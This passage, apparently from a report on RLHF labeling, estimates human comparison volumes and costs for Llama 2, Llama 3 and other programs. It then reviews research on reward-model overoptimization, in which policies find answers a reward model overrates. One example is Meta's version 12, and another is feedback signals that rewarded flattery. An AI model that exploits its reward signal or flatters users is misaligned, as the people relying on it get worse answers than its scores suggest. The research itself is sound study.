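The last Llama 2 batch was 45 times the size of the first, and the last seven batches contained 80% of all the comparisons. The first four together contained 89,000 comparisons, fewer than an average week. Touvron and colleagues explain that they brought in more raters over time and that raters got faster as they learned the task. A developer who starts from nothing should therefore expect much lower throughput in the first month than later.

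Meta also moved more of its labeling work to comparisons early on. It had been paying people to write example answers, but it stopped after 27,540 because a check of 180 examples showed that the model's own answers were often as good.

At two minutes per comparison, an average week took about 3,400 rater-hours, or 340 people working ten hours each. The final week took 8,300 hours, or 830 people. The whole collection took about 47,000 hours. If raters earn the $31 an hour used earlier and a vendor keeps 35% of the price, the collection would cost about $2.25 million.

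The true hours may have been higher. The average Llama 2 answer had 234 tokens, or about 175 words if a token is three-quarters of a word. Reading two answers of that length in full takes about 88 seconds at normal speed, and breaks and quality checks raise that to nearly 140 seconds of paid time. Raters also wrote the prompts.

Meta collected new comparisons every week but gave its raters new versions of the policy less often. Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions with reinforcement learning or a related method. If they spaced the versions evenly over the 14 weeks, each was in use for just under three weeks. The last three batches contained about 640,000 comparisons, 45% of the total and more than any other three consecutive batches. With that spacing, this is roughly the most that raters could have collected while one version was in use.

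Even those comparisons covered more than one version of the model, because Meta took the two answers in each pair from different variants for more variety. Meta also trained the reward models on another 1.5 million comparisons from other organizations' datasets. It used these to get started while its own labels were still coming in, and kept them because they did no apparent harm. Touvron and colleagues still considered it important to gather new labels on the latest model before each round of tuning.

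### Why near-ties yield less per hour

Llama 2's raters also recorded how strongly they preferred the answer they chose, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Over the 14 weeks, the share of pairs rated "negligibly better" or unsure rose sharply, and the share rated "significantly better" fell. Touvron and colleagues attribute this to the model's improvement, because it often gave raters two answers of equally high quality.

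The reward model for helpfulness had difficulty predicting these near-ties:

| How raters described the chosen answer | Reward model agreed with the rater |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% |

The reward model's 54.7% agreement with the near-tie labels was barely better than chance. If we use its agreement as a rough estimate of how reliable the labels are, the earlier formula for mislabeled examples implies that one "significantly better" label is worth about three "better" labels or about 43 near-ties. The figure of 43 is surely too high, because some of the disagreement comes from the reward model's own mistakes on close pairs.

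Answers also grew longer, so reading two in full would have taken about 60 seconds in the first batch and 98 seconds in the last. If near-ties rose from 20% to 40% of pairs over the same period, an hour of reading would have yielded 48 clear preferences at the start and 22 at the end. Meta collected far more comparisons each week by the end, but under these assumptions each clear preference took more than twice as much reading time.

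Safety labels had a similar weakness. In only 18% of the safety pairs was the preferred answer safe and the other unsafe, so raters had to judge five or six pairs on average to find one such pair. Both answers were safe in 47% of the pairs and both were unsafe in 35%. A reward model trained with an additional penalty for misjudging safety agreed with raters on 94% of the mixed pairs, but on only 57% of the pairs where both answers were safe.

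Harder prompts can offset some of this loss, because a model that answers easy questions well may still make visible mistakes on difficult ones. Meta moved from simple prompts to more complex ones as Llama 2 improved. The reward model's scores for answers to the newer prompts fell, which suggests that the prompts had become harder, but near-ties still became more common.

### Llama 3's six rounds

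*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports what share of Meta's human comparisons fell into each category, but not how many Meta collected each week. General English made up 82%, coding 7%, reasoning and tool use 6%, and other languages 5%. Meta collected new comparisons in each of six rounds of training.

At two minutes each, a million comparisons would take about 33,000 rater-hours. About 69,000 of them would be comparisons of code, or 11,500 per round if Meta spread them evenly. The weekly volume can be small for any subject that needs specialist raters, even when the total is large.

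Raters again used four levels of preference, but Meta was stricter about near-ties than before, keeping only pairs rated at the two strongest levels for training. It could still reuse the prompts from the pairs it discarded. For each prompt that raters had written, Meta typically had its latest model write 10 to 30 answers and used the reward model to pick the best one as a training example.

Meta also asked raters to improve some of the answers they had chosen, by editing them or by telling the model what to change. This gave three ranked answers, with the edited version first. A rater who has already read both answers can provide three pairs instead of one by spending extra time on the edit.

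In each round of Llama 3's training, Meta trained the reward model on all the comparisons collected so far, except near-ties. It then trained the policy mainly on the latest batches, in which the answers came from the best models of the previous rounds. This step used direct preference optimization, which adjusts the policy to favor the chosen answers over the rejected ones without using a reward model's scores.

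Raters sometimes compared answers from specialist versions of Llama 3 instead of the main model. Meta trained these versions for programming and for languages other than English, and used their answers to collect higher-quality labels. Those labels show what a good answer looks like, but they may not cover mistakes that only the main model makes.

Meta found human labeling largely impractical for very long documents, because reading them is slow and tedious. Its long-context training examples averaged about 37,400 tokens of background, which would take a person about two hours to read. Meta mostly used earlier versions of Llama 3 to write these examples. It also generated more than 2.7 million coding examples with its own models, partly because this was cheaper and did not depend on the raters' expertise.

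### Comparing the volumes

The next table puts the programs on the same footing. For InstructGPT, it converts rankings into comparisons of two answers.

| Program | Comparisons | Rater-hours at two minutes each | Weekly volume | Labels on newer policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | 64,832 | 2,160 | large batches, not weekly | some |
| InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues) | equivalent of 66,000 to 149,000 | 2,200 to 5,000 | not given in the dataset tables | a minority |
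| Anthropic's assistant (Bai and colleagues) | 162,000 | 5,400 | 4,400 in the weekly stage | 22,000 |
| Llama 2 (Touvron and colleagues) | 1,418,091 | 47,300 | 101,000 on average, 249,000 at the peak | up to about 640,000 for one version, if versions were evenly spaced |
| Llama 3 (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*) | percentages only | 33,000 per million | six rounds | the latest batches, for training the policy |

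Even totals for the same data can differ. Touvron and colleagues list OpenAI's summary dataset at 176,625 comparisons, nearly three times the number of training comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues report. The larger count probably includes comparisons that OpenAI collected to evaluate its models.

These programs needed little labor compared with what today's vendors supply. Llama 2's busiest week would take less than a quarter of the 36,000 to 44,000 hours a day estimated earlier for Mercor, and all 14 weeks would take a little over one day's hours. Most of Mercor's hours go to other kinds of work, however.

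A developer without Meta's budget would collect fewer comparisons. At the price assumed for Llama 2, the typical $500,000 contract would buy about 315,000. Over six weeks, that is about 52,000 a week, half of Llama 2's average and twelve times that of Anthropic's weekly stage. If raters gave the two weakest ratings to half of the pairs, Meta's Llama 3 rule of discarding those pairs would leave about 26,000 a week for training.

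## Which new outputs need a new human label

Very few new outputs need their own human label. If all of them did, labelers could not keep up, because Cursor's Tab model handles about 28,000 requests in a week for every comparison that Llama 2's raters delivered in an average week.

People can mean three different things when they call an output new:

- It is **new text** if the model has never written exactly those words. Almost every long answer is new text. If a policy gives each token of a 234-token answer (Llama 2's average length) a probability of 70%, the chance that a second attempt produces the same answer is about one in $10^{36}$.
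- It is **unfamiliar** if it is unlike the answers raters have already judged, for example because it is much longer or about another subject.
- It is **mis-scored** if the reward model ranks it above an answer that people would prefer, or below one they would like less.

Only answers that the reward model mis-scores need correcting. Unfamiliar answers are more likely to be mis-scored, but the model can also score them correctly, and it can mis-score familiar answers.

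Unfamiliar answers are also hard to count. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models repeat themselves and each other even on open-ended requests. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the answers formed two main clusters. If that is right, raters could cover most of the answers by judging a few from each cluster. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind* (2026) disputes the finding, having found no such concentration in 750 time metaphors from 15 models. Answers to the same prompt share a subject, so a similarity measure will rate them as alike even when their ideas differ. The number of answers counted as different therefore depends heavily on the cutoff for similarity.

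### Rewordings, new subjects and new tricks

Suppose someone asked for two ocean animals, raters preferred "Dolphin and shark." to a longer answer, and the policy now writes "Shark and dolphin." The old judgment still applies, but the reward model may score the two versions differently. In *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025), a language model paraphrased the questions and answers in a standard test of reward models. A conventionally trained reward model lost 5 percentage points of accuracy on ordinary chat questions and 12 on safety questions.

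Format mattered even more. In the test's math problems, the correct answer always appeared in a box and the wrong one under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

Errors like these need a correction but no new human label, because people have already judged the content. A developer can copy the old label onto the reworded pair, or train the reward model to give a paraphrase about the same score as the original. Wu and colleagues took the second approach, which cut the loss of accuracy on altered chat questions from 15 points to 8, but accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 94% to 91%. Copied labels may also be wrong, because a paraphrase can be less clear or polite than the original, and raters might then choose differently.

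A familiar style in a new subject is a harder case. Suppose raters have often preferred short numbered steps in answers about phone settings, and the policy starts answering tax questions the same way. The old labels won't show whether a tax step is wrong. Only someone who knows the tax rules can tell whether the reward model scores these answers correctly, so the developer needs at least a small test by qualified raters. If the raters agree with the reward model, the developer doesn't need more labels.

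Meta had a similar problem with language. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained AI chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The model often replied in English to people writing in Hindi, and the reward model favored English replies to Hindi prompts. The researchers collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model and added training examples based on the failures. On a deliberately difficult test set, the failure rate fell from 75% to 1.5%. In broader measurements, the latest version still answered Hindi messages in the right language only 86% of the time, up from 62% two versions earlier.

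Outputs that score well through a new trick most clearly need new labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a language model write thousands of answers to each question and kept the one a small reward model scored highest. A much larger reward model stood in for human judgment. One question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winner among ten answers was "A sponge", which the small model scored 0.23 and the large one 0.48. The winner among 100 was about a tornado. The small model scored it 0.90 and the large one −0.34, so sampling more answers had only found one that the small model badly overrated.

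Human judgment is hard to replace here. The winner among 30,000 answers was about a pothole. The large model scored it above the sponge answer, but few people would.

Some unwanted behaviors don't come from the reward model. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the answers before the reward model scored them, so training could not reward emoji. The average emoji count still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier messages in the conversation. More comparisons would not have helped, so Meta cleaned up the prompts instead.

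### Counting errors instead of outputs

One comparison can correct the scores of many answers, because the reward model applies what it learns to similar ones, so the number of outputs is a poor guide to the number of labels needed. The reward model also has to score answers that the policy writes during training, which are not among the product's outputs. In the most developed method of Asghari and colleagues, the program wrote at least 32 answers for every simulated label it requested. People could judge everything written by a specialist product with a few hundred users and still miss a way of exploiting the reward model that appears only in training.

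A more useful count is

$$\text{labels needed per week} = \text{new errors that affect training} \times \text{labels to correct each}$$

A reward model's error affects training if the score is wrong by enough to matter and the policy often writes the misjudged kind of answer or is being pushed toward it. Suppose a chatbot's reward model favors English replies to Hindi speakers and scores flattery too highly. The developer has two errors to correct, whether the chatbot writes ten million answers a day or a hundred million.

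A developer can look for such errors with a random sample. If raters judge 400 new pairs from the current policy, the developer can estimate the reward model's rate of agreement with them to within about five points, whether the policy wrote ten thousand answers that week or ten billion. If the rate is lower than on earlier pairs that the reward model did not train on, the reward model may be making such errors.

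Single votes may be too noisy for this check. In one experiment, Meta had three raters judge each pair, then trained several reward models on the results. The models that scored each answer separately matched a single rater's vote on 59 to 60% of pairs, about the same as before training. On pairs where all three raters agreed, their accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%. The noisier single votes hid this improvement, although the unanimous pairs are probably easier and so overstate accuracy on the rest.

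A random sample will also miss rare tricks, so it helps to look where errors are likely. Meta groups prompts by similarity, discards near-duplicates, and then adjusts the mix to resemble actual use. It also limits each character to 3% of the conversations.

To find difficult prompts for training, the team first chose those with the lowest average scores. Long conversations tended to score low for reasons unrelated to difficulty, so this method selected four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations. The team switched to prompts where the scores of several answers varied widely. Wide variation suggests that the answers really differ, which makes comparing them more informative, but it doesn't reveal errors that the reward model makes consistently.

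### How far a policy can move

Some errors appear only once the policy has moved a certain distance from its starting point. Gao and colleagues measured this with a simulated rater, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because people would have had to judge too many pairs. The simulated rater labeled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train smaller reward models. They then optimized answers against the smaller models and tracked the simulated rater's score, which they treated as the true reward.

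They measured distance with KL divergence. For each answer the trained policy writes, this takes the natural logarithm of the ratio between the trained policy's probability of writing it and the original policy's, then averages over the answers. If every answer the trained policy writes is 20 times as likely as before, the divergence is about 3.0 nats. Picking the best of $n$ answers from the original policy gives a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000.

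The true reward first rose with distance and then fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gain well:

$$R_{\text{best of } n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The first formula applies to picking the best answer from a set, and the second to reinforcement learning. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model and its training data. The researchers chose the first formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for 60,000.

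Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2 when picking the best answer. The true reward peaks at $d = 2.5$, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25. At $d = 5$ the gain is zero, although the reward model still scores the answers highly.

The reward model's own score rose roughly in proportion to $d$, though the researchers could not find a formula that fitted it well. If it rose exactly as $ad$, the gap between it and the true reward when picking the best answer would be

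$$(a - \alpha)d + \beta d^2$$

Gao and colleagues attribute the first part to noise. Choosing outputs with high scores partly means choosing those whose scores are too high by chance, so the true gain is smaller than the score suggests. Under simple assumptions, though, noise alone would never make the true reward fall, so they think the decline comes mainly from distribution shift. This is the $\beta$ part, which grows faster with distance.

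More labels raised the true reward and reduced the later decline, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly changed the error measure (0.686 to 0.684, where guessing gives 0.693), while training on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

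A policy with five times as many parameters peaked at almost the same distance, so a larger policy did not reach the reward model's limit sooner. The researchers caution that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the formulas may fail for models that can.

Distances also can't be compared across training methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than picking the best of several answers to reach the same true reward, so a safe limit for one method can't be applied to the other.

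### What later work has changed

Gao and colleagues also worked out what relabeling should do. If $k$ rounds each cover an equal share of the distance, and each new reward model is as good near its own starting point as the first was, then

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k)$$

At a given distance, going from one round to two adds as much true reward as going from two to four. The distance at which the true reward peaks grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Relabeling does not reduce the part of the gap that comes from noise. The researchers expected the formula to break down beyond some number of rounds but did not test this.

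In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and simulated labels on 1,000 prompts per round. The reward models became more reliable, but for most methods the gains shrank after the third round, and a small amount of overoptimization (the score rises while true quality falls) remained after the fourth. Training each reward model on all the labels so far worked much better than using only the newest. Runs that continued from the latest policy often failed to recover from early mistakes, so restarting each round from the original policy was safer.

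The same pattern appears in methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, which Meta used for Llama 3. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline.

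The missing formula for the number of labels came in September 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved that, in a simplified model, the true gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is how much answers vary in quality, and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the others. A policy can at most find the best relevant answer among those compared, and the expected best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows.

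By this rule, the useful distance grows with the logarithm of the number of labels. Collecting ten times as many labels adds only about 2.3 nats, regardless of how many the developer already has. Moving the model further without more labels brings no gain and risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with 600 to 300,000 simulated comparisons. For their smallest reward model, the square root of the logarithm of $M$ explained 99% of the variation in the best true reward, compared with 80% for the square root of $M$ and 57% for $M$ itself. A plain logarithm fitted almost equally well there, so returns clearly diminish, but the exact curve is less certain. The pattern held when about a third of the labels were wrong.

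Two features limit what this result implies for relabeling. The theory treats the quality of each answer as unrelated to that of any other, whereas a real reward model uses what it learns about one answer to judge similar ones. More importantly, the theory assumes that the developer chooses the pairs before seeing any results, and in the experiments every answer came from one fixed policy. The slow growth therefore describes one-off labeling. Aouad and colleagues leave fresh labels on a changed policy to future work, along with tests on human preferences and real policy training.

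### Fifteen versions at Meta

Nie and colleagues offer rare evidence from a live product. Between January 2024 and April 2025, Meta developed 15 versions of its character model, starting from Llama 3.1. The first seven preceded the public launch in July 2024, and after that a new version came out about once a month.

For each version, the team relabeled recent conversations, then gave the new version to about 10% of users for a week while a similar group kept the current one. The test measured how regularly people used the characters (breadth) and how much they used them when they did (depth). Both measure use of the product, which isn't the same as the quality of its answers.

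The team also tested its reward models on batches of comparisons collected after the models were trained. The table shows how often each model agreed with the raters on pairs of replies in recorded conversations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
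| October 18 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 18 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 29 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Each reward model did well on the batches it was trained on but poorly on the next one, collected 25 to 41 days later. When raters chatted with the characters live, agreement on later batches was even lower, at 50 to 55%. Retraining on the new batch restored it to between 63 and 67%.

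This is direct evidence of mis-scoring, but the fall is hard to interpret for two reasons. Nie and colleagues don't state whether the pairs used to test a reward model on its own batch were separate from its training pairs. If they weren't, part of the drop only reflects the model having memorized its training pairs. Besides the policy, users' conversations also changed between batches, and the product gained features such as image generation. Still, whatever the cause, a reward model that is close to guessing on next month's comparisons needs regular retraining.

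Fresh prompts helped independently of fresh labels. The team trained two copies of the same model, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from earlier versions. Depth of use was 10.6% higher and breadth of use 1.6% higher with the copy trained on recent prompts.

### Version 12 and the 65% ceiling

Before each release, the team used reward models to compare the new version's replies with the previous version's. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the new reply scored higher. One reward model was trained on users' conversations and another on internal ones, in which staff and contractors tested the characters.

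| Version | Released | Win rate, user model | Win rate, internal model | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Aug 2024 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | Sep 2024 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | Sep 2024 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | Oct 2024 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | Nov 2024 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | Jan 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
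| 14 | Feb 2025 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | Mar 2025 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on the user model, but breadth did not improve and depth fell. The team concluded that training had pushed the policy into answers that the reward model scored unreliably. The internal model's win rate of 43.7% was a warning sign that didn't depend on the live test.

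Meta then decided that win rates should stay below 65%, and ideally near 60%, and that a large difference between the two reward models should count as a red flag. The win-rate ceiling limits how far each version can move before new labels arrive, which fits the finding that a reward model fails beyond a certain distance.

The evidence for a 65% ceiling is weak. Version 11 scored 66.5% and was one of the most successful releases. Version 14 scored 68.1% after Meta had set the ceiling, and it produced the largest gain in breadth. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept to the limit, but elsewhere they describe a limit of 70%, which version 14 would have met. The disagreement between the two reward models identifies version 12 more clearly, since only its internal win rate fell below 49%. But any threshold is a guess when there has been only one clear failure.

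Users' own reactions could not replace the raters. Meta tried several, including whether someone continued the conversation within ten minutes and whether they gave a thumbs-up. These two roughly matched the preference model's verdicts in a small study, but the team found them too noisy and too easy to exploit as direct training targets:

- People rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and saved it for the final answer, so the signal favored wordy replies over useful questions.
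- They often gave it at the end of a conversation, where thanks and compliments are common, so the signal rewarded flattery.
- Some kinds of conversation attracted far more positive reactions than others, so a model could predict the reaction from the kind of conversation without assessing the reply.
- A reaction often reflected the mood of earlier messages.

A thumbs-up in a long conversation is a much less clear judgment of one output than the accepted edits that Cursor trains on. Meta used the two signals only to help rank candidate training examples and kept raters' comparisons as the main source of reward.

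## How many human labels one correction takes

The number of labels needed to correct an error depends partly on its size. In the earlier example, the reward model predicted that raters would choose a 400-word answer over a 200-word one 88% of the time, but they chose it only 40% of the time. About a dozen comparisons would show that the prediction was wrong. If the reward model predicts 55% and the true figure is 45%, showing the error takes about 200. These numbers are minimums because they cover only one kind of pair. The reward model also has to learn which other answers the error affects, and that can take far more labels.

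Label efficiency is how much the policy or the reward model improves per human comparison. Researchers usually measure it by comparing how many labels two methods need to reach the same result. If one method needs 200,000 labels and another 20,000, the second is ten times as efficient.

For a developer with a fixed supply of raters, needing a tenth as many labels saves as much time as hiring ten times as many people. The 30 dermatologists in an earlier example could supply about 1,300 usable comparisons a week, so a correction that takes 25,000 labels would need about 19 weeks of their work. If the same correction took 2,500 labels, they would need about two weeks.

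### Four ways to use the same labels

Asghari and colleagues compared four methods on the same starting policy, a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. They used 200,000 training prompts, on subjects from coding to creative writing, and requested one comparison per prompt. To measure progress, they estimated how often a rater would prefer the trained policy's answer to the starting policy's on 1,000 other prompts.

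| Method | Whose answers raters compare | How the program picks the pair | When the models update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | the starting policy's | at random | once, after all the labels arrive |
| Periodic | the latest policy's, renewed every 25,600 labels | at random | from scratch in each round |
| Online | the current policy's, renewed every 64 labels | at random from sixteen answers | in a small step every 64 labels |
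| Uncertainty-guided | the current policy's, renewed every 64 labels | the pair whose outcome is most uncertain | in a small step every 64 labels |

Offline labeling did worst and the uncertainty-guided method did best. It needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline labeling reached with 200,000. At the $1.18 worked out earlier for a short chatbot comparison, those labels would cost less than $23,600, compared with $236,000 for offline labeling.

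The online methods needed one change to work. Each training update pushes the policy toward an answer in proportion to $p - 0.5$, where $p$ is the reward model's probability that a rater would prefer that answer to the other one. If $p$ is 0.73 for the better answer, its push is +0.23 and the worse answer's is −0.23. Earlier online methods that worked this way improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented the collapse by adding a small positive number to every push. If that number were 0.02, the pushes would become +0.25 and −0.21. Their change gave better results than slowing the learning or going back to a version from before the collapse.

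Updating the policy directly from raters' choices, without a reward model, beat offline labeling but fell well short of the online method. One likely reason is that a reward model can apply what it learns from one comparison to many answers that no rater sees.

### One pair out of 120

The uncertainty-guided method requests a label for the pair, out of 120, on which a hundred variants of the reward model's scoring layer disagree most. The variants differ because each contains a random part that training never changes. Where there are plenty of labels, the trained part learns to compensate for the random part and the variants make similar predictions, but where there are few, the random parts still make the predictions differ. Together, the hundred variants add well under 5% to the size of the reward model.

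Variation between the predictions is a better reason to label a pair than an average prediction close to 50%. Suppose four variants all put the probability at 50% on one pair, but put it at 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% on another. The average is 50% in both cases. The first pair could be two wordings of the same answer, in which case the rater's choice is random and the label is wasted. On the second pair, the rater's choice shows which variants were wrong.

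The ratio of answers to labels mentioned earlier comes from two batches of prompts. In each step, the policy writes sixteen answers to each of 64 prompts, and the program requests one label per prompt. After updating the reward model, the program has the policy write sixteen answers to each of 64 new prompts and requests no labels for them. The ratio is

$$\frac{(64 + 64) \times 16 \text{ answers}}{64 \text{ labels}} = \frac{2{,}048}{64} = 32 \text{ answers per label}$$

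In each step, 128 of the policy's 2,048 answers, about 6%, appear in a comparison. A run with 20,000 comparisons has about 313 steps, and the policy writes about 640,000 answers. The policy then trains on pairs that the reward model scored, including the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Only about a quarter of these pairs go to the simulated rater.

The extra answers cost little. Banerjee and colleagues quote $0.08 per million output tokens for a hosted model of about this size. At 234 tokens an answer, the 2,048 answers in one step would cost about four cents, while 64 labels at $1.18 would cost $76. Scoring the answers and updating the models take more computation, but a developer short of raters can usually afford it.

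Choosing more informative pairs may save less rater time than the reduction in labels suggests, because those pairs can take longer to read. Asghari and colleagues give an example about why the US government restricted private gold ownership in 1933. The least informative pair is two nearly identical sentences, about 60 words in total, which take about 15 seconds to read at normal speed. The most informative pair is two longer answers that support the same conclusion with different reasoning, about 230 words in total, which take about 58 seconds. The researchers chose this example because it was extreme, and random pairs would fall somewhere in between. If the selected pairs took twice as long to judge as random ones, a tenfold saving in labels would be a fivefold saving in rater time.

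### Simulated choices and a projected gain

A reward model made all the choices in this experiment in place of human raters. It was built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger model than Gemma, and Google had trained it on real human feedback. It scored the two answers, converted the scores into a probability of preferring one over the other, and drew a choice at random with that probability.

The simulated rater was therefore inconsistent, as people are, but its errors were random and it had only one set of preferences. It did not reproduce human errors such as skimming a long answer, misreading the instructions or copying a choice from a chatbot. The same simulator scored the final policies, so if it overrated some kind of answer, a policy that learned to write such answers would count as improved.

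The 20,000 choices also don't include the labels used to develop the method. Asghari and colleagues developed all four methods by trial and error, using labels that cost them nothing. A developer who repeated this work with paid raters would also have to pay for the labels used in failed runs.

The paper's most striking number, a 1,000-fold gain, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted this curve to the win rates of each method:

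$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ choices, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted separately for each method. The win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate, and $b$ determines how quickly. If both curves are extended, a million uncertainty-guided labels would match a billion offline labels.

A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at a million imply that $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for the uncertainty-guided method as for the offline one. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at a million labels would be about 230-fold. The data can't show which ratio is right, because checking the 1,000-fold gain directly would take a billion offline labels, 5,000 times the number of training prompts. Collecting them from people at two minutes each would take 33 million hours, about 700 times as long as the whole Llama 2 collection.

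The tenfold gain was measured against offline labeling. A developer who already relabels in rounds should expect a smaller gain, because part of the tenfold gain comes from comparing the current policy's answers, which such a developer already does.

### Smaller gains elsewhere

Collecting more labels in the usual way often helps little. As a reason to look for better methods, Asghari and colleagues cite *Does RLHF Scale?*, a 2024 paper by Hou and colleagues, which found that the methods of the time improved only slightly with substantially more preference data. This agrees with the logarithmic returns that Aouad and colleagues later derived for one-off labeling. Asghari and colleagues also note that earlier work on choosing which pairs to label reported gains of two to five times, on a narrower range of prompts than their own. At that rate, a correction that took 25,000 randomly chosen labels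 would take 5,000 to 12,500.

*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024) tested a simpler rule. A Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters wrote eight answers to each prompt, which make 28 pairs. The researchers scored each answer by how much more likely the current policy was to write it than an earlier version was, then requested a label for the pair with the closest scores. A reward model again supplied the labels instead of a human.

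Labeling the pair with the smallest gap worked better than labeling a random pair, and labeling the pair with the widest gap worked worse. The policy's own scores matched the simulated rater's choice only 55% of the time on the closest pairs, compared with 63% on the widest, so labels on the closest pairs corrected the policy more often. Over three rounds of 5,000 labels each, policies trained on the closest pairs kept improving, while policies trained on random pairs improved for a round or two and then got worse.

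Some labels even made the policy worse. When the researchers ranked 20,000 pairs by the gap in scores, a policy trained on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest gaps did better than one trained on all 20,000. Using more of the labels in the first round than in the last also worked slightly better, probably because a better early policy produces better answers to compare in later rounds.

This rule might be less useful with human raters. Two answers can have close scores because the policy has not learned to tell them apart, or because they are equally good. People would often label equally good answers "neutral", and Meta discarded such near-ties when it trained Llama 3. The experiment could not detect this problem because it used a reward model, which returns a choice on every pair at no extra cost. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they counted every pair as equally expensive to label,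 although some are harder for people to judge.

More recent gains from steering what the policy writes are also modest. After three rounds with a simulated rater, Zhang and colleagues' method won 74.1% of comparisons with the starting model on prompts like those used in training, while ordinary relabeling won 72.5%. On a set of general prompts, the figures were 92.8% and 91.2%. Their method reached in two rounds the win rates that ordinary relabeling reached in about 2.4 to 2.6. If each round used the same number of labels, ordinary relabeling needed about 1.2 to 1.3 times as many labels.

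They also found that pairs worked better when both answers came from the current policy than when one came from the previous round's policy and the other from the original model, because the mixed pairs were often too easy. This fits the case for labeling new answers, but it also means the most useful comparisons are often the hardest for raters.

### AI labels for the same money

An AI judge is a language model that makes comparisons in place of a human rater. Its labels are so cheap that a developer can buy more of them than any vendor of human labels could supply. Banerjee and colleagues asked whether a fixed budget is better spent on human labels or AI labels. Earlier comparisons had used equal numbers of each.

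They priced human data at $1.30 per example, the estimate discussed earlier. For the AI data, a small Llama-based model wrote prompts using randomly assigned personas, then wrote two answers to each prompt. A larger model, Qwen-3-32B, judged every pair 32 times with the answers in random order, and the majority vote became the label. In total, the AI data cost about one cent per example for helpful conversations and two cents for summaries.

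| Budget | Human-labeled conversations | AI-labeled conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | about 9,800 |
| $400 | 307 | about 39,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | about 98,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested |

They also tested budgets of $200 and $300. At each budget, they trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters (Olmo 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5), first to imitate the preferred answers and then with direct preference optimization.

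For helpful conversations, most of the improvement from AI data came within the first few hundred dollars. Beyond that, Llama and Qwen levelled off, and Olmo's win rate fell from 88% to 79% at $1,000 as the share of its answers that stopped mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. For summaries, most of the gain came from the first $100. The gains plausibly levelled off because one small model wrote every example and one model judged them all, so further examples added little new information.

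By contrast, spending up to $1,000 on human data barely improved the models on helpful conversations. The researchers added the $13,000 tier to see whether human data would eventually catch up, and at that level it beat the best AI result for Llama and Qwen but not for Olmo. On summaries, it never caught up. Small amounts even made performance worse. Qwen's win rate on summaries fell from 41% before training to 20% after 230 human-labeled examples, and it rose back above 41% only after about 6,000.

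Mixtures of human and AI data nearly always did worse than the better source alone, and some did worse than either. The researchers had $13,000 to spend and put 95% to 99% of it into human data. AI examples were so cheap that even a 1% share bought about 1.3 AI-made conversations for every human-labeled one. On summaries, Llama won 52 to 56% of the time with a mixture, 59% with human data alone and 72% with AI data alone.

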